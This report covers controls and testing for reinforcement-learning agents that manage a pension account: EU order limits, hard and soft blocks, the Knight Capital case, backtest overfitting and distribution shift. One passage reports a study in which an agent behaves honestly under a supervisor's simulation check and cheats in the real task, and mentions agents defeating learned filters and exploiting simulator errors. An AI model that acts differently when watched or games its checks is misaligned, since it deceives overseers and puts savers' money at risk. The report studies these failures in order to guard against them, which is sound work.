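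According to the briefing, automated portfolio rebalancing is algorithmic trading even if a person must approve each order. An agent managing a pension account would therefore be covered. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five controls, and the table gives a possible setting for each, assuming the equity fund trades on an exchange at EUR 50 a unit.

| Control | What it stops | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
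| Price collar | Orders at a price outside a set range | Within 2% of the last traded price |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much money | EUR 6 million |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many units | 120,000 units |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 500 messages an hour |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | Stop after two rebalances in a day |

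Both the value and volume limits are needed because they catch different faults. If a faulty price feed shows the fund at EUR 5 instead of EUR 50, a program buying EUR 5 million of it will order a million units, which actually cost EUR 50 million. The value check uses the same wrong price, so it calculates the order at EUR 5 million and passes it, but the volume check blocks it because a million units is over the volume limit.

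The throttle matters even for an agent that trades once a day. If a scheduling fault ran the agent ten times in an afternoon, and the turnover check reset each time, the account could trade half its value without failing that check. Article 15 requires the system to switch off after a set number of repetitions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it. If they waited for the trade to complete, a program could send several orders before the first one counted.

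A firm can leave out a control that doesn't apply to its trading, or whose purpose another control already serves, but it has to justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

ESMA expects firms to base the settings on data and to document their reasons. It says that firms designing the controls should consider trading signals from several technologies, including reinforcement learning. Firms need to choose a collar's reference price carefully. With daily volatility of 1%, a 2% collar around the previous day's close would block trading at the current price on about 5% of days, rising to about 32% with volatility of 2%. The agent could then be unable to sell in the volatile markets where the VaR limit requires it to. A collar around the last traded price avoids most of this, but gives less protection if prices fall in many small steps. Article 15 therefore requires collars that work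 over a period of time as well as order by order.

Firms are also expected to count how often each control is triggered. A count of zero could mean that the orders were fine or that the limits were too loose. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TradeGauntlet*, a simulation study of trading controls, that an absence of alerts does not by itself establish that an agent complies.

### Hard and soft blocks

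ESMA distinguishes two kinds of block. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can then confirm the order. Hard blocks are mandatory, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

In the example account, the hard block on order value might be EUR 6 million and the soft block EUR 5.2 million. The program could place an order for EUR 5.5 million because the account has grown to EUR 110 million, 5% of which is EUR 5.5 million, or because it has the wrong value for the account. A person can find out which within minutes.

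The trading, risk management and compliance functions should set the hard limits together. A trader may not override a hard limit, even with someone else's consent, unless the limit has first been thoroughly reviewed, and any change must involve risk management and compliance. ESMA does not regard a block as hard if a trader can lift it from the desk. Traders also may not get around a block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

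RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade and a limited time. Risk management must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorize it. Soft blocks are less strict, and firms may let the trading desk choose the settings if the traders are trained to do so.

These rules assume a human trader, and soft blocks work poorly for an agent that trades without approval. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take deliberate effort, such as typing in the order again, but a program can do this instantly without anyone reconsidering the order. For an unattended agent, a soft block should hold the order until a person has reviewed it, and the mandate should state what happens if nobody responds before the market closes. Neither the agent nor the developers who train it should be able to change any limit. The developers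 have a motive to loosen limits, since one that keeps blocking their agent's trades makes their results look worse.

### Parent and child orders

Firms usually split large orders before sending them to the market. An execution algorithm might divide a purchase of EUR 5 million, the parent order, into 50 child orders of EUR 100,000 and send them over an hour. If the firm checks only the child orders, a parent order of EUR 50 million passes because each of its 500 child orders is small. If it checks only the parent order, a fault in the execution algorithm can send too many child orders, or one that is far too large. ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to both, and to compare the running total of the child orders with the parent order.

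Without that comparison, software at the American broker Knight Capital sent about four million unintended orders in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight was left with a net USD 3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and bets of USD 3.15 billion against 74 others. It lost more than USD 460 million, according to the regulator's order, which Courthouse News quotes.

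The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before its orders reached the market. According to Advisor.ca, the SEC said one example of a missing control was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. This simple check would work equally well on a reinforcement-learning agent's orders because it doesn't depend on why the software sent them.

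### The broker's own checks

Knight paid USD 12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule, formally Rule 15c3-5. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any check, a practice known as naked access. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at USD 20, could produce 120,000 orders worth USD 720 million in two minutes.

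The rule requires a broker to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive authority over these controls, with a narrow exception for customers that are registered brokers themselves. A pension fund's asset manager therefore can't raise the broker's limits to suit its own agent. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule already applied to Knight when its software failed, and the SEC also faulted Knight's reviews of its controls.

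RTS 6 has a similar requirement for European firms that give clients direct electronic access to an exchange. The firm has to run its own checks, separate from the client's, and only the firm may set the limits used in those checks. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to apply their own price collars and limits on order value and volume. ESMA tells firms not to rely on the venue's controls alone.

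None of these outside layers checks the pension fund's mandate. The broker's thresholds limit the broker's own exposure, so a broker that allows EUR 20 million of orders a day will pass a EUR 5 million purchase whether the account holds 50% or 80% in shares.

### Valid orders that add up to a bad portfolio

If the example account had only the five order controls from the table, the agent could take it from 60% to 90% equity by buying EUR 5 million of the equity fund every day for six days. The controls would allow this because every order would have a sensible price and size, and the system would rebalance only once a day. Article 15 also requires firms to block orders that endanger the firm's own risk thresholds, and to control exposures to individual clients where appropriate. But one client's account can be far outside its mandate without bringing the firm close to its thresholds.

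The asset manager therefore has to check the portfolio that would result from each order, counting orders already sent but not yet filled. It should also check the orders of a rebalance as a group. For example, an agent managing an account with 60% equity, 38% bonds and 2% cash might order the sale of EUR 5 million of bonds and the purchase of EUR 5 million of equity. If a price collar blocks the sale and the purchase goes ahead, cash falls to −3% and the account has borrowed money. Completing the sale first avoids this.

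A portfolio check can enforce only the limits that someone wrote down. An account that may buy individual shares, with at most 5% in any company, could put 3% into each of 20 banks. Every holding would pass, but 60% of the account would depend on one industry. The example account can't do this because it holds only two funds, but its agent could still buy fund shares one day and sell them the next, within every limit, and gradually lose money on trading costs. Order checks are designed to catch errors and breaches of limits, so they usually miss bad investment decisions.

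### How corrections change what the agent learns

If the program corrects the agent during training, the agent learns from results it did not choose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. In the ordinary model, the policy π chooses an action with probability π(a | s). In theirs, the executed action has probability

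P_A(a | π, s)

How the program changes an order can depend on the agent's whole policy π as well as the state s. How these changes affect the agent depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming the agent will be free to take the best action next time. Langlois and Everitt proved that it converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions. Such an agent would keep choosing 85% equity if that earned the most, however often the program reduced it. Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and favour those that earn the most, adapt to the corrections and exploit any gaps in them.

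Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small artificial environment. An agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and in both cases it could cheat for extra reward. Before the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the task if the policy cheated there. The Q-learning agent chose the real task, tried to cheat in both settings, and was stopped. The agent trained with evolution strategies behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in the real task, so the supervisor let it proceed. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, although it earns less reward, because its failed attempts reveal the flaw in the reward.

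This is a good argument for checks that do plain arithmetic on the actual order. An agent can't get a program that adds up the holdings to count 85% equity as 70%, but it may be able to mislead a check that predicts its behaviour. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to experience every action in every state repeatedly, which a strict cap prevents. If the program always cuts 85% equity to 70%, the agent never receives the return from holding 85%. The theory applies better to checks that sometimes let an action through than to a permanent cap.

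Developers can partly choose how the agent responds to corrections by choosing which action to record in the training data. If the data contain the executed action, Q-learning ignores the correction. If they contain the requested action, Q-learning treats the correction as part of how the market works, and the agent plans around it. This planning is useful for the turnover cap, because an agent that has learned it can sell only 5% of the account a day can start selling early when volatility rises.

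Projection can also turn different requests into the same allocation. The nearest permitted allocation to 100% equity is 70/20/10, the same as for the request for 85/10/5, so both requests earn the same reward and the agent can't learn from it which is closer to the limits. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and show that it can leave an agent stuck on a request whose corrected version is not the best permitted action.

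A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction:

w‖u − ũ‖²

With w = 0.01 and the 70/20/10 projection, the penalty is 3.5 basis points for requesting 85/10/5 and 14 for requesting 100% equity, which pushes the agent towards the permitted range. Unlike a penalty for breaches, this one doesn't have to be large enough to deter the agent, because the program enforces the limit anyway. If w is too low, the agent learns more slowly or needs more corrections, but the account still stays within the cap.

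Developers can also build the projection into the policy, so that training calculates how changing the requested action would change the corrected one. Markgraf and colleagues found that action aliasing did more harm in this design than in one that treats the projection as part of the environment. With suitable penalties, however, the built-in design matched or beat the alternative on a range of control tasks. It takes more computation, and none of the tasks they describe involves a market.

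An agent trained with corrections may come to depend on them. It has no reason to avoid asking for 100% equity if the check always changes the request to something acceptable. If the firm later moves the agent to a system that rejects forbidden requests instead of correcting them, the account may stop trading. If the check fails, nothing in the agent's policy keeps equity below 70%.

An agent trained without corrections, by contrast, may need correcting almost every day, like the unconstrained agents that Yıldız and colleagues tested. The corrections also put it in situations that did not occur in training. In its simulator, it held 85% equity the day after choosing that allocation, but in the real account a correction leaves it with 63%, and it has to choose its next trade from there.

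Developers should train the agent with the same checks it will have in real trading, penalize it when they correct its requests, and record both the requested and the executed allocation every day. They should also run the finished agent in a simulator with the checks switched off. The share of its requests that break the mandate in this test shows how much the account depends on the checks.

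## Testing the agent before it manages real money

Pre-trade checks can keep an agent within its mandate, but it can still slowly lose money on permitted trades. Developers therefore test whether the agent's trades do better than holding the benchmark. They test in stages, starting with tests that put no money at risk.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest on untouched data | Whether the agent would have beaten simple methods in one stretch of history | Whether the result was luck, or how the agent's own orders would have moved prices |
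| Simulator | How often the agent breaks limits over thousands of artificial years | Profit in real markets |
| Paper trading | Late data, scheduling faults, accidental use of future information | Real prices for real orders |
| Small live account | Actual trading costs at that size | Costs at full size, or skill within a reasonable time |

Backtest data can provide an independent test only once. If the agent does badly on data from 2024 and 2025, and the developers change its reward and run the test again, those two years have influenced the design. A good second result is then much weaker evidence that the agent works.

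A simulator can produce as many years of market data as the developers want, so it is the best place to count breaches. Simulated profits mean little, because an agent can learn to exploit errors in the simulated prices or costs. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that such agents can fail catastrophically on new data. Testing on a second simulator, built differently from the one used in training, catches some of these cases. One simple way to build a simulator is the block bootstrap, which Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) used to enlarge their training data in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*. It cuts the price history into blocks of consecutive days and joins them in random order. This preserves short-term patterns within each block but breaks up a three-year bear market. It also can't produce a day worse than the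 worst in the record, so developers have to write harsher scenarios by hand.

In paper trading, the finished agent receives live prices and produces orders that nobody sends. The developers can't have tuned the agent to these prices, because the prices didn't exist when they froze it. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) praise Leinweber and Sisk for a similar approach. The two researchers presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. The weakness of paper trading is that the agent's orders never move the price, and the developers have to assume the price at which each order would have been filled.

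### How a backtest flatters an agent

The most damaging error is to give the agent information from the future. If someone misaligns two columns of data by a day, the example account's agent may know each morning whether shares will rise that day. Even with its 5% turnover cap, it could hold 62.5% in shares on days they rise and 57.5% on days they fall. At a daily volatility of 1%, it would earn about 0.02% a day more than it would by holding a constant 60%, or about 5% a year before costs.

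Many backtests let the agent trade at the same closing price it used to make its decision. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) measured the effect of this in *Beyond Model Capacity*, using a simple momentum rule that held the 15 Taiwanese shares that had risen most over the previous 60 days. Over 18 months, the rule returned 308% when it traded at that closing price and 215% when it traded a day later.

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026) notes that data suppliers can revise historical values, so repeating a backtest exactly requires a saved copy of the original data. Some training methods deliberately use future data. The reward used by Karzanov and colleagues compares the agent's allocation with the best one for the next 14 business days, and estimates risk from data up to 42 business days ahead. This is legitimate in training, but a developer who uses this reward has to leave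 at least 42 business days between the training and test periods.

Trading costs can erase an agent's advantage. Song and Xiang (2026), in *When News Gets Old*, tested agents that chose weekly among portfolios of ten US shares. When they raised the fee from 0.1% to 0.3% of the amount traded, one agent's return fell from 18.0% to 12.3% a year. Buying and holding the ten shares earned 17.2% a year at either fee.

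Test results also depend on the assumed speed and price of trades. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) tested the same agents on the same market paths, changing only the rules for filling orders. The agents' ranking often changed in a market with two assets. It was more stable with more assets, but the example account has only two funds and cash. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a language-model agent beat buy-and-hold by 13.7 percentage points in a simulated market, but by only 2.6 points when its orders arrived late.

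A backtest on today's list of companies leaves out those that failed. All 103 companies in the Taiwanese data had a price on every one of 2,561 days, so none had collapsed or left the exchange. Lin and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating the failure of up to 20 of them on random days, with losses of 30% to 100%. The return from holding all 103 fell from 240% to as little as 175%. The example account's agent can't pick companies, but its developers could make the same mistake by testing on an equity fund they chose because it had survived and done well.

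### One lucky training run

Training uses random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), a method based on PPO had a Sharpe ratio of +1.33 on held-out data with one seed and −3.06 with another, under the same settings. Lin and colleagues trained one configuration five times from the same seed, and its return relative to an equal-weight portfolio still ranged from −83 to +307 percentage points. This is probably because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences that result grow over 1,200 training episodes.

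Some methods give steadier results across runs. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026), for example, reports narrow confidence intervals across ten seeds. But a developer can't know in advance whether a method will be steady, and a handful of runs is too few to find out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues, who found that when they compared methods on Atari games using five runs each, useless changes looked beneficial more than half the time.

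The remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and report them all. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) used a protocol frozen before the experiment, with 30 named seeds, and accounted for all 2,940 planned runs. Each account's final value was also recalculated from its recorded trades and fees, a check that would work equally well on a live account.

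Training more agents does not add market history to test them on. Lin and colleagues trained 100 agents but scored them all on the same 345 days. If those days happened to suit one style of investing, every agent that had learned that style would do well. The amount of independent evidence therefore depends more on the number of days than on the number of agents.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

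A developer who tries five rewards, four discount factors and five seeds, and keeps the best agent, has run 100 trials. The best of them will look excellent even if none has any skill. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected best of N independent ones as:

(1 − g) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

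Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, g is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For N = 100 this gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. This figure is divided by the square root of the number of years of data, so over five years the best of the 100 would still show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. Over the same period, 45 trials are enough to produce a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

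The formula assumes that trials are independent, but agents that differ only in their discount factor often trade alike, so 100 of them may count as only 30 or 40 trials. The developer still has to record every attempt, including abandoned ones, because the correction requires the total number.

Testing the winner on a separate period helps, but less than most people expect. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) note that experienced researchers already know what markets did in that period, and that a different period might have given a different answer. They also cite advice against such tests with fewer than 1,000 observations, which would take about four years to collect for an agent that trades daily and about 83 years for one that trades monthly.

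Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4) )

SR is the measured daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days, s is the skewness of the returns and k is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are common. SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone. The developer calculates it by multiplying the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials by the result of the formula for the expected best.

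For example, the best of 100 agents might have a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. If the 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, SR₀ is about 1.14 a year. If returns are normally distributed, the agent's deflated Sharpe ratio is 79%. The same record would score above 99.9% if it were the only agent tested. The agent would need a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 to reach 95%.

The 79% means that an agent whose true Sharpe ratio was only 1.14 would have scored below 1.5 about 79% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent has skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors. The correction for skewness can't help if the record contains no crash.

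The probability of backtest overfitting tests the selection process instead of the winner. Bailey and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Put the daily returns of all N trials in a table, with one column for each trial.
2. Cut the table by date into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose 8 of the 16 blocks and find the trial with the best Sharpe ratio in them.
4. Rank that trial against the others in the remaining 8 blocks.
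5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing 8 blocks out of 16.

The probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which the strategy that performs best in one half of the data falls below the median in the other half. The customary approach would be to reject a strategy when this probability exceeds 5%. In one overfitted example, it was 74%. The winning strategies had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in the blocks used to choose them, and about 78% of them lost money in the other blocks.

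With reinforcement learning, the table should contain only days that none of the agents trained on. Otherwise both halves contain data the agents have memorized, and an overfitted agent can rank first in both. A low probability of overfitting also doesn't guarantee a profit, because one agent can consistently rank first among 100 agents that all lose money.

Lin and colleagues show that a careful search for better settings can achieve little. They varied eight settings one at a time, chose the best combination by a rule fixed in advance, and trained 100 agents with it. On the validation years, the tuned agents' median return above an equal-weight portfolio was 13.3%, compared with 6.0% for agents with the original settings, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On the test period, 35 of the 100 tuned agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 of those with the original settings,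 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Comparisons with simple methods

The best-known positive result comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, which Sood and colleagues at J.P. Morgan first presented in 2023 and reposted in February 2026. They trained PPO agents to divide money among the sectors of the S&P 500 and cash. They ran ten rounds, each with five random seeds, using five years of data for training, one for validation and one for testing. They compared the agents with mean-variance optimization, the standard textbook method, which calculated the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio from the previous 60 days of returns. From 2012 to 2021, the agents averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.17 and returned 12.1% a year, compared with 0.68 and 6.5% for the textbook method.

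This shows only that the agents beat one weak benchmark, since 60 days of returns are a very poor guide to which sector will do best next. The test also ignored trading costs and didn't compare the agents with an equal-weight or buy-and-hold portfolio. The S&P 500 rose by about 14% a year over the same decade, before dividends. The agents took less risk than the index usually carries, so they may still have done well for that risk, but a fixed mix of the index and cash would have been the obvious comparison.

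Lin and colleagues made the comparisons that Sood and colleagues left out, and the result was negative. They trained their agents on data up to 2021 and tested them from January 2025 to July 2026. The agents held 15 of the 103 Taiwanese shares at a time and paid 0.15% on every purchase and sale.

| Strategy | Return after costs | Return before costs |
|---|---|---|
| All 103 shares, bought once and held | 240% | 241% |
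| All 103 shares, reset to equal weights daily | 218% | 219% |
| Momentum rule | 308% | 351% |
| 15 random shares, traded as often as the agents (median) | 189% | 217% |
| The 100 agents (median) | 190% | 219% |

Of the 100 agents, 29 beat buy-and-hold and 36 beat the daily equal-weight portfolio. Without trading costs, 39 would have beaten buy-and-hold. The test did not detect an advantage over random selection, although a modest one remains possible.

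The network was large enough to do better. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the momentum rule, 25 of 32 copies beat buy-and-hold. This isn't evidence that the network can discover a profitable strategy, because the researchers picked the rule knowing it had worked in this period. When they continued training eight of the copies with PPO, seven ended up holding shares that matched the rule's choices about as often as would be expected by chance.

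The most useful finding for a developer is that the median agent did worse on the years it had trained on than a typical portfolio of 15 random shares that never traded. Measured by the agents' own reward, the agent scored −10.98 and the portfolio scored +0.92. More than half of the gap came from trading that didn't pay for itself. Anyone can run this comparison in an afternoon, and there is no need for a more elaborate test if the agent fails this one.

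The study covers only one type of agent, in a very strong market. Because the agents always had to be fully invested, it also can't show whether they could have helped by moving into cash.

Song and Xiang's results are less one-sided. From 2023 to 2025, their agent using only market data earned 19.1% a year after costs, while an equal-weight portfolio earned 17.6%. But the agent took more risk, so its Sharpe ratio was 1.00, compared with 1.13 for the equal-weight portfolio, and its maximum drawdown was 13.0%, compared with 10.4%. A trustee who cares about drawdowns would probably have preferred equal weights.

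Other studies found gains after costs. In *Optimal Portfolio Construction* (2025), a method that combines reinforcement learning with a statistical allocation rule beat an equal-weighted portfolio of US sector funds by 2.8 percentage points a year, and beat the same rule without reinforcement learning by 1.8 points. Its excess return over equal weights was 0.69 times its tracking error. The reported returns imply a test of about five and a half years, so the excess return was about 1.6 standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but could be due to luck. *The Exploratory Multi-Asset Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports an advantage after costs, over a longer test of 13 years.

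Karzanov and colleagues studied the case closest to the example account. Their agent moved between developed-market shares, global government bonds and a 60/40 mix of the two, and paid 0.25% in trading costs. They trained 20 agents for each period, judged the average, and reported an improvement on the 60/40 portfolio. A version trained only to maximize return overfitted and failed to find profitable strategies for new data. Charging full costs from the start of training often produced an agent that never changed its allocation, so they raised the costs gradually.

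Language models have a poor record so far. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), 90% of the combinations of model and risk profile in the PortBench benchmark failed to beat an equally weighted portfolio in 2024. Models that followed every rule still had large drawdowns under stress.

### What a live record can prove

Live results are free of most backtest errors, but they accumulate slowly. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly:

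√((1 + SR²/(2q)) / y)

Here SR is the yearly ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. With daily returns, the standard error is very close to 1/√y. For a true ratio of 0.8 to lie 1.96 standard errors above zero, y has to be (1.96/0.8)², or about six years. After six years, the agent still has only a 50% chance of passing, because its measured ratio is as likely to fall below 0.8 as above it. An 80% chance takes about 12 years. These figures assume that volatility stays constant. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uncertainty changes when calm and turbulent periods cluster, as they do in real markets.

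A Sharpe ratio of zero is also too low a bar for a pension fund. It means doing no better than cash, and a plain 60/40 portfolio can be expected to beat cash over the long run. The trustees want to know whether the agent beats the benchmark. An agent that beats it by 1% a year with a tracking error of 2% needs about 15 years to have an even chance of showing that it does.

Short track records do harm because people act on them even though they reveal little about skill. An agent with no skill has a 16% chance of an annualized Sharpe ratio above 2 in its first three months. Trustees who review such an agent every month and add money after good results will eventually give it more money because it was lucky.

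The same caution applies to a clean compliance record. If an agent has gone 250 days without a breach, the highest daily breach rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

This is about three days a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trading days, or 12 years. The calculation gives every day equal weight, but a year in which volatility never rose enough for the VaR limit to matter provides no evidence about that limit.

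Trading costs are much easier to measure than the agent's return relative to its benchmark. If the gap between the expected and the actual price varies by 0.1% from order to order, 100 orders give the average cost to within about 0.01%, which is enough to distinguish the assumed cost of 0.05% from a cost of 0.08%. After 100 trading days, the agent's yearly return relative to its benchmark is still uncertain by more than 3 percentage points either way.

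### Evidence for each increase in capital

Trustees can measure an agent's costs and find its faults within months of live trading, but they need many years of results to judge its skill. They should therefore demand evidence of skill before the agent receives any money. Later increases can depend on the costs and faults found in live trading. A schedule for the example account might look like this, with the rest of the EUR 100 million in the benchmark's funds.

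| Stage | Agent's capital | Loss when the 15% halt triggers | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper trading | None | None | On untouched data and after costs, the median training run beats the benchmark and a simple rule. The deflated Sharpe ratio of its excess return is at least 95%. |
| First live account | EUR 1 million | EUR 150,000 | Three months in which staff can reproduce every paper order from saved data |
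| Second | EUR 10 million | EUR 1.5 million | 100 live orders at no more than the assumed cost, and no active breaches |
| Third | EUR 30 million | EUR 4.5 million | The same again with the larger orders |
| Full account | EUR 100 million | EUR 15 million | A further year that includes days when the VaR limit restricted the agent |

The test in the first row is the hardest to pass, and the agents trained by Lin and colleagues would have failed it. If an agent can't pass, the fund loses little by staying with its benchmark.

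The intermediate steps are there because large purchases can move prices. At EUR 1 million, the turnover cap limits the agent to buying EUR 50,000 a day, which hardly moves the price of a large fund. At full size, it can buy EUR 5 million a day, so low trading costs in the first account don't justify skipping the intermediate steps.

The trustees should decide in advance when to review the agent and what would send it back a stage. One possible trigger is trailing the benchmark by 4 percentage points in a year, which is two standard errors if the tracking error is 2%. An agent with no skill would hit this trigger about one year in 44. An agent that trails the benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year would hit it only about one year in six, so the trigger is more reliable for detecting severe underperformance than moderate underperformance.

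The trustees can gradually widen the agent's investment limits as well as increase its capital. They could start by letting it hold 55% to 65% in shares instead of 40% to 70%. If shares beat bonds by 20 percentage points in a year and the agent stayed at its minimum throughout, it would trail the 60/40 benchmark by about 1 point instead of 4.

Retraining produces a new agent, which has to start the schedule from the beginning. A firm that retrains every quarter will never collect a long live record for any agent. Instead, it has to test the retraining procedure by repeating it at many past dates and reporting how every resulting agent performed.

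## When markets stop resembling the training data

An agent's test results show only how it behaves in markets like those in the tests. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for live conditions that differ from the training data. When this happens, a policy with frozen parameters keeps applying what it learned, even if that no longer holds.

### Four changes that can mislead an agent

Sometimes the agent's inputs leave the range it trained on. Between 2010 and 2019 the VIX, an index of expected share volatility, never closed above 48. On 16 March 2020 it closed at 82.69. A neural network trained on that decade would still have produced an allocation, but its training data would have contained no examples with the VIX near that level.

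In other cases the inputs look normal but no longer predict the same returns. MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026), in *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, developed a trading signal on 24 US stocks, fixed the direction in which to use it, and applied it to 82 others. The signal trailed an equal-weight portfolio by 0.43% a year, and using it in the opposite direction trailed by 0.30%. Because the test changed the stocks but not the period, it shows that a learned relationship can fail on other stocks, but it doesn't measure how quickly one weakens over time.

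Correlations can also rise together in a sell-off. If n assets each have volatility σ and every pair has correlation ρ, an equal-weight portfolio has a volatility of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

An equally weighted portfolio of 20 shares, each with a volatility of 30% a year, has a volatility of 17% when the correlation between the shares is 0.3 and 27% when it is 0.8. The portfolio's risk rises by more than half even though no single share has become riskier. In the example account, bonds normally cushion falls in shares. If shares have a daily volatility of 1% and bonds 0.5%, a change in their correlation from −0.3 to +0.5 raises the one-day 99% VaR of a 60/40 portfolio from EUR 1.3 million to EUR 1.7 million. The mandate's VaR test would not detect this increase because it leaves out bonds.

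Finally, the agent's own trades can change the market, and so can the trades of other firms with similar strategies. In most training simulators, the agent's orders don't affect prices, so an agent trained in one has no experience with this problem.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable computer-driven hedge funds lost heavily within three days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, couldn't see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Every day it bought the US shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better:

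w_i = −(R_i − R_m)/N

Here w_i is the weight of share i, R_i is its return on the previous day, R_m is the average return of all shares, and N is the number of shares. The weights add up to zero, so a general rise or fall in the market should matter little.

| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −2.95% |
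| 10 August | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The three losses add up to 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the strategy's 2006 record. The main share, bond and currency indices showed no remarkable moves on 7 and 8 August.

Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage debt. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Profits from such strategies had been shrinking for years, and funds had borrowed more to compensate. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007.

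The evidence is indirect, and the 2007 paper calls its hypotheses tentative. Using transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, found that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year. They also concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing on 8 August, so each sale moved prices more.

Cutting risk after the losses was the wrong response. A fund that had borrowed to multiply its positions by four would have lost about 27% of its capital by the evening of 9 August. A day later, it would have been down only about 4% if it had kept its positions, but still down 27% if it had sold everything that evening. Many of the affected funds had reduced their positions by then and missed part of the rebound.

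None of these funds is known to have used reinforcement learning, but the losses were worst where holdings overlapped most. Firms that train agents on the same price history with the same open-source tools could end up with similar holdings without knowing it. The example account is less exposed because it holds two broad funds, though it would still lose value if many pension funds with VaR limits sold shares on the same day.

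### Failure without an error message

Unlike a server crash, a break in the link between signals and returns triggers no alert. The agent still reads its data, produces weights that add up to 100%, and sends orders that pass every pre-trade check. The only symptom is a run of poor returns, which a sound agent also has from time to time.

An agent that is losing money through ordinary bad luck should keep running, because its test results are still good evidence about its future and stopping it gives up its advantage. If the market has shifted, the agent should be stopped, because those results describe a market that no longer exists and the expected loss grows every day it runs.

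It can take years of returns to distinguish a failed signal from bad luck. Suppose an agent has beaten its benchmark by 1% a year with a tracking error of 2%, and its main signal then reverses so that it trails by 1% a year. The drop of 2 percentage points in average annual performance takes four years to reach two standard errors. By then the agent has lost about 4% against the benchmark, or EUR 4 million on a EUR 100 million account.

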